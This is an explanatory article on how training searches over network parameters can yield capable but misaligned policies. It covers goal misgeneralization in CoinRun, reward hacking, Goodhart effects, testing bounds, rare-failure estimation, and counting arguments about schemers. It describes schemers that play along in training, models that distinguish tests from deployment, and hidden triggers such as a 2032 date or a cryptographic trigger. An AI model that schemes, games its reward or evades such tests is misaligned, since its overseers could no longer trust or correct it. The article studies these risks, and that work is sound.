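# How search over a neural network's parameters can find capable but misaligned policies

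## Policies, parameters and three ways of searching

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. In a plain network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, adds another list of parameters, and applies a simple non-linear function. Training changes the parameters but not the rest of the design. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a survey of training methods, reports that a network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 60 million parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters.

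Developers choose a measure of how well the network performs and run a search for parameters that make the measure high, rather than setting the parameters by hand. The search returns a network that scores well in the situations that training covers. AI safety researchers worry about how that network behaves in other situations, because very different systems can earn the same score.

### A coin at the end of the level

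*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a small video game that illustrates the problem. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and collecting the coin earns the only reward. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the layouts vary, but the coin is always at the far right.

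The network that plays this game is a *policy*: a rule, fixed by the parameters, that maps what a system observes (here, the screen) to what it does (here, the next move). Write $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they fix. Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), state the training problem as

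$$\max_\theta F(\theta), \qquad F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\,[\,r(\pi_\theta, \xi)\,],$$

where $\xi$ stands for everything random in one play-through and $r$ is the reward that the policy earns in it. The average $F(\theta)$ is the *training score*. For a network that learns from labelled examples, a good score means a low *loss*, the average error on those examples. Language models fit the same mould, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sets out: the prompt is the observation, the response is the action, and a reward function rates the response.

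Two policies could be equally good at dodging obstacles but have different goals. One heads for the coin, wherever it is. The other heads for the right-hand end and ignores the coin. In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the two policies make the same moves and earn the same reward, which means $F(\theta_{\text{coin}}) = F(\theta_{\text{right}})$ exactly. More levels of the same kind or more careful scoring would not make their scores differ, but a level with the coin in the middle would. An agent might also be heading for the tall wall beside the coin, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

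*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case. Two parameter settings can both do well on the training data but differ on later data. Which one training finds depends on random effects, such as the starting parameters, and on "inductive biases" (the tendency of a network design and training method to favour some solutions over others), rather than on the score.

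Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it can be made to do the task well there with little tuning, compared with learning from scratch. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing that task well without any tuning. The model does not need to represent the goal internally or desire it. If someone moves the coin to the middle of the level, a policy that runs into the first obstacle fails because it lacks capability, while one that clears every obstacle and runs past the coin is still skilled. The Langosco and colleagues ran this test, and their agents generally did run past the coin. This behaviour is consistent with "reach the right-hand end" but not with "collect the coin". Such a policy is *misaligned*, meaning that in some situations it pursues ends its developers did not intend. It was also misaligned during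 training, although its behaviour there did not show it.

This kind of failure is worse when the agent is skilled. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to follow an expert around a set of coloured spheres. When it was paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and accumulated penalties, while an agent acting at random would have scored near zero.

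### Random search

The crudest way to search is to draw whole parameter settings at random from a distribution called the *prior over parameters*, such as an independent bell curve for each parameter. This method has two versions.

```
Guess and check
  repeat: draw θ from the prior
  until F(θ) reaches the required score
  return θ

Best of N
  draw θ_1, ..., θ_N from the prior
  return the θ_i with the highest F(θ_i)
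```

Each draw requires one evaluation to get its score, which for the coin game means playing some levels. Draws don't depend on earlier results, so guess and check can reach any setting the prior covers and can't get stuck, but its failures don't improve later draws. If one setting in a million qualifies, it needs a million draws on average.

Hardly anyone trains large networks from scratch by guess and check, but theorists like it because its outcome is easy to describe. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) points out that guess and check is equivalent to a single draw from the prior, conditional on a good enough training score. So if "go right" has ten times the *prior mass* of "go to the coin", meaning that one random draw is ten times as likely to land on it, guess and check will return it ten times as often. Best-of-N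 gives the same odds among policies tied for the best score if it breaks ties at random.

Random search can also find competent policies. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) drew random settings for a network of more than four million parameters and kept the best player for each of 13 Atari games. These players beat two standard gradient-based methods of the time, DQN on three games and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice, under an hour of random search found a policy that scored 3,620. DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days, though on a fifth as many game frames. On Asterix, however, random search scored only 1,197, while A3C scored 22,140. Competent policies are evidently common enough under some priors for random search to find them in some games, but there is no reason to expect this for tasks in general.

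### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies keep one current setting $\theta_t$ and improve it by trial and error around that point. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, repeat three operations:

1. Draw $n$ random noise vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$ and form the variants $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance.
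2. Score each variant: $F_i = F(\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i)$.
3. Move to a new setting by a weighted average of the noise, with the scores as weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i .$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the parameters move. Suppose there are only two variants, one with noise $\epsilon$ and one with the opposite noise $-\epsilon$. If the first reaches the coin and earns 10 while the second dies and earns 0, the sum is $10\epsilon$ and the parameters move by $5\alpha\epsilon/\sigma$, towards the first variant.

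Best-of-N search around a starting point can use exactly the same draws as evolution strategies, but it uses their scores differently. As *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains, best-of-N search keeps the top-scoring variants unchanged, while evolution strategies combine all the scores into one estimate of the direction that raises the score.

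The method uses only one score per variant, so it works with any reward, even one that isn't smooth. Each step takes $n$ evaluations, which can run in parallel. Because the machines share their random seeds, each has to send the others only a single number. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. Earlier work used 10,000 or more variants per step on networks with a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) needed only 30 per step on language models with billions of parameters.

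Evolution strategies move locally, but they sample a neighbourhood of parameter settings rather than a single point. They climb a blurred score, $\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)$, which averages $F$ over random perturbations of $\theta$. Two settings with the same $F$ can have different blurred scores if small disturbances ruin one and leave the other intact. Evolution strategies then favour the sturdier setting, and Qiu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the resulting networks did withstand disturbance better. This matters for the coin example, but we can't determine from the formula whether "go right" or "go to the coin" is sturdier.

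The genetic algorithm is a close relative that skips the averaging. Such and colleagues kept the best members of a population of 1,000 networks, copied them with random noise added, and repeated the process. A mutated copy can land beyond a dip in the score that would stop a method that follows the slope, and the algorithm beat random search in all 13 games. But a copy can only cross a dip if its mutation is large enough. In a maze that rewarded reducing the straight-line distance to the exit, the genetic algorithm got stuck in a dead end. Evolution strategies and two gradient-based methods also failed in this maze.

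### Stochastic gradient descent

Almost all large networks owe their parameters to *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) or a refinement of it. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. SGD picks a small random batch $S$ of training examples, computes the gradient on them, and takes a short step the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\theta),$$

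where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$.

Its advantage is that it gets the gradient with relatively little computation. Estimating the gradient by nudging each parameter in turn would take millions of evaluations for a network with millions of parameters. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, computes every entry of the gradient at once. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the computation required as typically equal to two to three evaluations and always under six, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives it as often four to five. By either figure, the computation relative to one evaluation does not grow with the number of parameters, though backpropagation can use a lot of memory.

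SGD uses only the slope at the current parameter setting, so it cannot jump to a better setting that lies beyond worse ones. Its path also depends on the random order of the training examples, so two runs with the same starting point, data and step sizes can end in different policies.

The coin game poses a difficulty, because there is no slope to compute. The reward is 10 or 0, and the rules of the game are not something that backpropagation can pass through. *Reinforcement learning*, training by reward rather than by worked examples, often gets round this with a policy gradient. The policy outputs a probability for each possible action, the computer samples actions from those probabilities, and the search differentiates the probabilities instead of the game:

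$$\nabla_\theta F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the whole play-through and $a_t$ is the action taken on seeing $s_t$. In this plain version, a play-through that ends on an obstacle has $R = 0$ and leaves the parameters unchanged. A play-through that reaches the coin makes every action in it more probable, and most of those actions were moves to the right.

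According to Salimans and colleagues, policy gradients differ from evolution strategies in adding noise to the actions rather than to the parameters. The variance of a policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions $T$, while the variance of an evolution-strategies estimate does not depend on $T$. This favours evolution strategies when episodes are long and actions have lasting effects.

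Developers of language models use both forms of gradient training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the work that follows the initial training on text into tuning on example answers, tuning to human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reinforcement learning is local in two further ways. It can strengthen only responses that the model already produces now and then. And the objective often includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, which *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* writes as

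$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, KL a measure of how far two distributions differ, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Where the search starts therefore counts for a great deal.

### Selecting on behaviour

Random search, evolution strategies and SGD all select on behaviour. Backpropagation passes through the network's internals, but it differentiates a score of the network's outputs on training inputs. If $\theta_{\text{coin}}$ and $\theta_{\text{right}}$ both already earn the maximum score, the expected gradient is zero at both, so SGD stays at whichever it reached, apart from noise.

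*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that patterns of computation inside a network gain influence when the behaviour they cause brings reward. Quite different motivations can therefore do equally well in training. A system might aim at reward itself, follow a patchwork of habits that happens to earn reward, or be a *schemer*, which performs well in training to gain power for some later end of its own. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on the motive. According to the first essay, everything other than reward decides between equally rewarded motives, and it groups these influences together as "implicit priors".

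To select on goals, developers would have to measure them, for example by reading them off the network's internal computations. The essay calls this white-box selection and says that current methods would probably not stay reliable once developers optimised against them. The practical alternative is to test behaviour in a wider range of situations. Putting the coin in unusual places would distinguish the two coin policies, but this is still selection on behaviour, and it helps only with differences that somebody thought to test.

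The coin game's reward is correct, so the intended policy at least ties for the highest score. A flawed reward is worse, because an unintended policy can then score strictly higher than the intended one. For example, a coding system may face a faulty test that it can pass only by writing wrong code. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*, and when the reward is flawed in this way, a harder search makes it more likely.

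The size of the search matters even without such a flaw. Ten random draws may contain no policy that gets past the first obstacle, while ten billion may contain thousands that finish every level. The best of them may not divide between "coin" and "right" in the same proportion as the mediocre ones. The question is therefore which policy a search finds, given a space of parameter settings with some way of moving through it, a training score, and a budget of evaluations.

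## What a probabilistic model of random search predicts at a given budget

The model gives an exact prediction for random search, which depends on the prior probability of each kind of policy, the score each kind gets, and the number of draws in the developer's budget.

### How long a rare policy takes to find

Take a class of policies with prior mass $p$. Each draw misses the class with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent draws all miss it with probability

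$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

Finding the first member of the class takes $1/p$ draws on average. A developer who makes that many draws has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance rises to 95% with three times as many draws and falls to just under 10% with a tenth as many.

Among policies that reach the required score, guess and check chooses in proportion to prior mass. If the intended ones have mass $p_I$ and the misaligned ones $p_M$, then

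$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{reached the score}) = \frac{p_M}{p_I + p_M}.$$

The number of draws does not appear in this formula, so a policy that qualifies on the tenth draw is exactly as likely to be misaligned as one that qualifies on the ten-millionth. A larger compute budget makes the search more likely to find a qualifying policy but does not change the probability that the policy is misaligned.

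This holds only while the required score stays fixed. Developers with more compute usually want a better policy, so they may raise the required score, which can exclude different proportions of the intended and misaligned policies.

### Keeping the best draw

In best-of-N search, the score a policy needs to be selected rises automatically as the budget grows. Suppose that intended policies have prior mass $10^{-6}$ and score 0.90, that misaligned policies have prior mass $10^{-8}$ and score 0.95, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the reward, and that everything else scores lower. These masses are invented, and researchers dispute how large the real ones are.

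Guess and check with a threshold of 0.90 needs just under a million draws on average and returns a misaligned policy about 1% of the time. Best-of-N returns a misaligned policy whenever its draws include one, no matter how many intended policies they also include. The probability that N draws include at least one misaligned policy is $1-(1-10^{-8})^N$.

| Draws | No policy scoring 0.90 or more | Intended policy | Misaligned policy |
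|---|---|---|---|
| $10^5$ | 90.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| $10^6$ | 36.4% | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| $10^7$ | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| $10^8$ | practically never | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| $10^9$ | practically never | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At the smallest budget, best-of-N behaves like guess and check. Most searches fail, and about one success in a hundred is misaligned. Ten million draws nearly guarantee a competent policy, and it is usually the intended one. Further search raises the score but also the chance of misalignment, and beyond about 70 million draws the misaligned policy is the more likely outcome. A developer who liked the results of many searches at a million draws would be badly wrong to expect the same at a billion.

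If the intended policies score higher than the misaligned ones instead, more search does no harm, because the search returns an intended policy once it has found one. The risk can also rise and then fall as the number of draws grows. If the example also includes a third class, made up of intended policies with prior mass $10^{-10}$ and a score of 0.99, the search still returns a misaligned policy about 90% of the time at $10^9$ draws, but almost never at $10^{11}$.

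A general formula covers all these cases. Rank the policies by score, breaking ties at random, and let $x$ be the fraction of the prior that ranks above a given policy. Let $m(x)$ be the share of policies at that rank that are misaligned. Guess and check, with a bar that a fraction $q$ of the prior clears, returns a misaligned policy with a probability equal to the plain average of $m$ between 0 and $q$. For best-of-N the probability is

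$$\int_0^1 m(x)\, N(1-x)^{N-1}\, dx,$$

which puts most of its weight on the top $1/N$ or so of the ranking. So the effect of a bigger budget depends entirely on whether misaligned policies become more or less common towards the top.

### How strongly best-of-N selects

The usual measure of selection strength is the KL divergence between what the search returns and what a single random draw would return. Averaging the logarithm of the weight $N(1-x)^{N-1}$ over the policies that the search returns gives

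$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

with natural logarithms. This comes to 1.4 for ten draws, 5.9 for a thousand, 12.8 for a million and 19.7 for a billion. Selection strength therefore grows slowly: at large budgets, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 2.3.

The formula comes from work on language models, where the draws are responses to a prompt instead of parameter settings. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to the true value when every outcome is so rare that $N$ draws are unlikely to repeat one. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is its value when best-of-N always returns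 the better output, but the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

Similarly, in the two-class example, the true divergence stays at $\log 10^8$, about 18.4, once the search nearly always returns a policy that scores 0.95. At $10^{12}$ draws the formula gives 26.6, which is too high because the extra draws can't find a policy with a better score. For guess and check, the divergence is exactly $\log(1/q)$, which is 13.8 with the bar at 0.90.

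### Where real training departs from independent draws

The model assumes independent draws from a fixed prior, but SGD and evolution strategies violate this assumption at every step. They may miss a class with a large prior mass because no path of improving scores leads to it, or reach a class with a tiny mass because the easiest path ends there. In experiments on small networks, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

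The model can still apply if a whole training run is treated as a single draw. A developer who trains twenty models from different random starting points and keeps the best is doing best-of-20. In the formulas, $p$ is then the probability that a run ends in a given class, rather than the class's prior mass. These probabilities have to be estimated by experiment, and $N$ will be small because each draw requires a full training run.

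The two-class example also assumes that the developer measures scores precisely. If each score is the fraction of 100 levels a policy completes, a policy with a true rate of 0.90 gets a measured score that varies by about 0.03 either way. At $10^8$ draws there are about 100 intended policies for every misaligned one, and the luckiest of those 100 will usually outscore it. With 10,000 levels the measurement error falls to 0.003, so the misaligned policy usually scores highest because its true rate is 0.05 higher. More precise scoring favours the misaligned policy in this example because the score measures the wrong thing.

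Finally, real policies do not fall into two classes with one score each. A network may pursue the intended goal in most situations and a different goal in a few, and its score may depend on how skilled it is at pursuing each. The curve $m(x)$ can represent the variation in scores, but someone still has to decide which policies count as misaligned.

### Score as true value plus error

In the two-class example, misaligned policies score higher by stipulation. A more general approach writes the training score $U$ as the sum of a policy's true value to its developers, $V$, and an error, $X$:

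$$U = V + X.$$

A search for high $U$ can succeed by finding high $V$ or high $X$. Which of the two it mostly finds depends on how quickly large values of each become rare.

In the mild case, the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. On average, each then contributes half of any high score. A policy at the one-in-a-million mark scores about 6.7 and has an average true value of about 3.4. At the one-in-a-billion mark, the figures are about 8.5 and 4.2, so the true value keeps rising with the score.

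Suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. This distribution is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. To reach a total of 10, a policy with a true value of 0 needs an error of 10, while a policy with a true value of 2 needs an error of only 8. Under a bell curve, errors above 8 are about 80 million times as common as errors above 10, so a little true value makes a high total far more likely. Under the heavy tail, they are only 1.6 times as common. For a total of 1,000, a true value of 2 makes success only 0.4% more likely. Good policies are then hardly more likely than average ones to reach the highest totals, so the policies that do reach them are hardly better than average.

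In this example, mild selection for a high score raises the average true value, but stronger selection brings it back toward 0. The average is 0 across all policies and about 0.8 among those that score above 3, roughly the top sixth. It falls to about 0.2 among those that score above 10, the top 1%, and to 0.02 among those that score above 100, the top 0.01%.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) If value and error are independent, value has a finite mean, and error has a sufficiently heavier tail than value, then

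$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Guess and check accepts any policy whose score $U$ is at least $t$, and best-of-N applies similar pressure, with $t$ near the cutoff for the top $1/N$ of the prior. If the errors in $U$ are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, then as $t$ rises, the average true value of the accepted policies falls back to that of a random draw. If instead large errors become rare faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper bound, that average grows without limit.

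Kwa and colleagues show that when the reward is heavy-tailed, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting one. Moving a probability of about $c/t$ onto outcomes with a reward above $t$ adds at least about $c$ to the average, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The KL penalty in language-model training therefore can't rule out such policies. They prove only that these policies exist, and whether training reaches them depends on the training dynamics.

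To see whether real errors are like this, the same researchers examined two *reward models*, networks that rate responses in place of human judges. One model's ratings of 16,000 language model responses roughly followed a bell curve, but its ratings of 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or word fragments) were harder to classify. A direct search for highly rated strings found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and cause a divergence of more than 13.

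This result would be reassuring if error were independent of value, but Kwa and colleagues think it is not. They show that dependence can spoil the result even with light tails. In their example, true value follows a standard bell curve. Error follows a bell curve twice as wide for policies whose value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of value, but the highest scores almost all belong to mediocre policies with large errors, so the average true value at the top goes back to zero. In experiments with learned reward models, true performance has fallen under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that some kind of dependence explains this.

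Many training scores also have a ceiling. For example, no policy can finish more than 100% of the levels in a game, so the error can't grow without limit. Once a search reaches the ceiling, the top policies are tied, and their prior mass determines which one the search is likely to select.

### What more tests buy

If developers can't change the prior, they can still add tests. Suppose that a misaligned policy misbehaves on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of possible test inputs, and that the developer draws $n$ of these at random. The policy passes every test with probability

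$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

If aligned policies always pass, each passed test multiplies the odds of misalignment by $1-\varepsilon$. To bring the odds down from $O$ to $O'$ takes about

$$n = \frac{\log(O/O')}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. Starting from odds of 1000 to 1 against alignment, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it takes about 1,150 passed tests to bring the odds of misalignment down to 1 in 100.

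The number of tests needed depends only logarithmically on the starting odds. If the odds were a million times worse, about 2,530 tests would be enough. The error rate matters much more. If the misaligned policies misbehave on one input in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the developer needs 11,500 tests, and at one in a million, 11.5 million. If $\varepsilon = 0$, no number of tests helps, which is the case for the "go right" policy in the coin game and for a schemer that can reliably tell a test from real use.

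When misaligned policies differ in how often they misbehave, the ones that tests rarely catch limit how much testing can help. Suppose the odds are again 1000 to 1 against alignment, and that 999 of those 1000 parts misbehave on 1% of inputs while the remaining part never misbehaves in a test. The first thousand tests remove nearly all of the 999 parts, which brings the odds close to even, and another million tests barely change them.

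The calculation also assumes that whoever grades the tests never mistakes bad behaviour for good, and that the tests are independent. The developer may learn little more from a thousand small variations on one level than from a single test.

Learning theory contains essentially the same bound. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, analysed guess and check on classification tasks, where each training example serves as a test. A "teacher" network defines the right answers, and $p$ is the probability that a randomly drawn network agrees with the teacher on all inputs of the relevant kind. Guess and check would come across such a network after about $1/p$ draws, so in effect it chooses from a class of only $1/p$ candidates, however many parameters the networks have. A candidate with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives $n$ examples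 with probability below $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Once $n$ is comfortably larger than $\log(1/p)/\varepsilon$, hardly any bad candidates are left. The exact result is that the error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n > \frac{\log(1/p) + 3\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this gives about 2,970 examples. The odds formula gives about 1,840 examples for odds of a million to one and a target of 1 in 100. The proof requires more because it must cover a search that stops at a random time. Buzaglo and colleagues also extend the result to searches that accept some errors on the training examples.

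The theorem implies that, given a moderate amount of data, guess and check will return a good policy even if good policies are extremely rare in the prior. But the guarantee covers only inputs like those in training. On the usual coin levels, "go right" always agrees with the intended policy, so it counts as correct under the theorem.

### The same test after training and during it

The tests so far have filtered policies from a search that did not use the tests. For example, a developer might have a list of training methods, 90% of which produce misaligned models, and an alignment test that is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. Of 1,000 trained models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. On average, it takes between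 five and six training runs to get a model that passes.

Passing a second test of the same quality, with independent mistakes, would raise the probability that a model is aligned to 90%. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned models to pass a weaker test, passing it raises the probability to about 2%.

If the developer adds the test to the training score to save those extra runs, the 50% figure may no longer hold, because it assumes that misaligned models pass only 10% of the time, and that rate describes models trained without the test. For example, every misaligned model that fails might have a close neighbour in parameter space that is also misaligned but passes. Gradient descent could then improve the score with a small change that hides the problem, while becoming aligned might need a large one. Almost every model would pass, aligned or not, so passing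 would provide almost no evidence of alignment, and the probability of alignment would stay near 10%.

No theorem guarantees that the answer is 10%. Some runs might become aligned under the extra pressure, if that were the easier change. The result depends on the path that training takes, so Bayes' rule alone cannot determine it. Guess and check avoids this problem because, even when it requires both a high score and a passed test, it returns a random draw from the policies that meet both conditions. The 10% pass rate would still need to be measured again, because misaligned policies drawn from the prior may differ from those produced by training.

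Testing after training also implicitly assumes that the methods on the list succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps training until something passes will eventually get a pass in either case, so the pass alone is no evidence of alignment, and the probability of alignment remains 10%. The number of earlier failures is informative, because the probability is still 50% if the first attempt passes but only 10% if the pass comes after one failure.

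### Failures too rare to sample

Even an uncontaminated held-out test with $n$ inputs usually misses failures much rarer than one in $n$. These failures matter because some systems handle billions of requests, and because a change in circumstances can make a rare failure common. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to estimate the probability of such failures without waiting for them to occur.

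*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its inputs contain convincing evidence that the year is 2032. To provoke the failure, testers would have to forge a convincing set of documents from 2032, and a capable model might detect the inconsistencies. Cryptographic triggers can be even harder to find. For example, the trigger could be any input that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros, so that checking an input is easy but finding one that works is practically impossible. To use an estimator of the failure's probability, testers need only describe a range of inputs that contains a working trigger somewhere, for example by randomising the names and details that they can't get right.

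*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare failures in small language models with one to four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's most likely output was one particular token, which happened on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model. When failures occur on one input in a billion, plain sampling with that budget has less than a one in 10,000 chance of finding any.

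One family of methods, *importance sampling*, samples inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change. Another method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs, so that $n$ runs yield $n^2$ artificial cases. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mixed result for ARC, which hopes to rely on methods that use a network's internals, because a search over inputs would fail to find cryptographic triggers.

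A later study from outside ARC, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), narrowed the gap. It points out that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. The study's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a probability of one in 100 million is eight successive chances of one in ten. It works on activations and moves step by step towards the region where the failure occurs. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on two-layer models. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

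ARC has meanwhile gone back to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's mean, spread and finer features of its shape. The paper proves that, at high precision, this is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width, for wide enough networks of fixed depth. When the method is used to estimate the probability of an event, its advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with the computation needed for $N$ samples, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than $1/N$.

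These networks had random parameters, though, and training creates structure that the approximations miss. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, and ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on one with 432 parameters. To be useful for safety, the methods would have to work on networks with billions of parameters.

One ARC researcher describes the eventual plan as using a model's parameters to estimate the probability of catastrophe, then training the model to lower that estimate. This makes a safety test part of the training score, so it has the same problem as the previous example unless the estimator stays accurate during that training. ARC hopes to keep it accurate by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms, but has no general method for this yet. It also lacks a precise definition of the behaviour to aim for and a way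 to handle realistic inputs, which nobody can write down as a formula.

### Search without a budget

The largest possible search would examine every parameter setting. A network with $n$ bits of parameters has $2^n$ settings, so nobody could run this search on a network of useful size. To consider what would follow if computation were no obstacle, Paul Christiano imagined a box called Opt in *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Opt takes any scoring program $U$ and returns the $n$-bit input with the highest score, using only $n$ times the computation needed to evaluate $U$ once.

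Opt returns the policy with the highest score, so prior mass matters only for breaking ties. It always returns a misaligned policy in the two-class example and always returns an intended one in the version with a third class.

Opt would make it easy to build a powerful and dangerous system. A developer would collect sensor data that includes a reward signal, use Opt to find a program that predicts the data well, and use it again to find the policy that earns the most reward in the predicted world. Given a long time horizon, that policy might well gain influence over the real world as a means to reward. The post leaves open whether anyone could use Opt to build an aligned system that is nearly as capable and needs few additional resources.

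In the comments, Ofer objected that a program returned by Opt might pursue its own goals. paulfchristiano replied that Opt could also search for inputs on which the program behaves badly. This would be far stronger than random testing because Opt could find a failure on one input in $10^{30}$ as easily as a failure on one in ten. The search would catch a policy that misbehaved only in 2032 if some input could make the policy act as though it were 2032.

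Ofer answered that how a deceptive program behaves on an input may depend on whether anyone can test it on that input, and doubted that people could write a program that recognises bad behaviour in every case. Opt needs such a program because it can only maximise a score that a computer can calculate. paulfchristiano hoped to get this program mostly by using Opt itself, and thought that anyone who could not judge behaviour on a given input also could not specify the right goal. They disagreed about whether a reliable judge is possible, and more search power would not resolve that.

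Another commenter, Buck, noted that even with a perfect judge, Opt can't directly find the policy whose worst input is least bad. Opt can find the worst input for a given policy, but to score each policy this way, the scoring program would have to call Opt, and Opt accepts only ordinary programs. A developer could still find a policy, search for an input on which it behaves badly, and refuse to run the policy if the search finds one. In the worst case, the developer would then have a system that does nothing.

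The post suggests that step-by-step search may be easier to align than Opt, because the current policy can help judge the next one at each step. A single call to Opt has no intermediate policy that could do this.

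## Arguments from counting possible policies

The formulas for random search depend on the prior mass of intended and misaligned policies, which nobody has measured for a large model. Some researchers have tried to avoid the need for this measurement by counting policies instead. They argue that if many more misaligned policies than intended ones would score well in training, training will probably produce a misaligned one.

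The best-known argument of this kind is about schemers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) estimates a chance of about 25% that an AI system would be scheming if it were somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently, understood how its developers were training it, and had been trained on long real-world tasks with the standard methods of the time.

### Why schemers might outnumber other policies

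Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each *episode*, the stretch of time over which training holds the model to account. The model could score well because it wants coins, because it wants something that nearly always comes with coins, or because it wants the reward itself. It could also want something unrelated, such as control of as many computers as possible in ten years' time, and collect coins so that the developers leave its goal alone and deploy it. Carlsmith sets out the argument roughly as follows:

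1. To score well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, closely connected with coins or reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode, provided that playing along in training is a good way to gain power later.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

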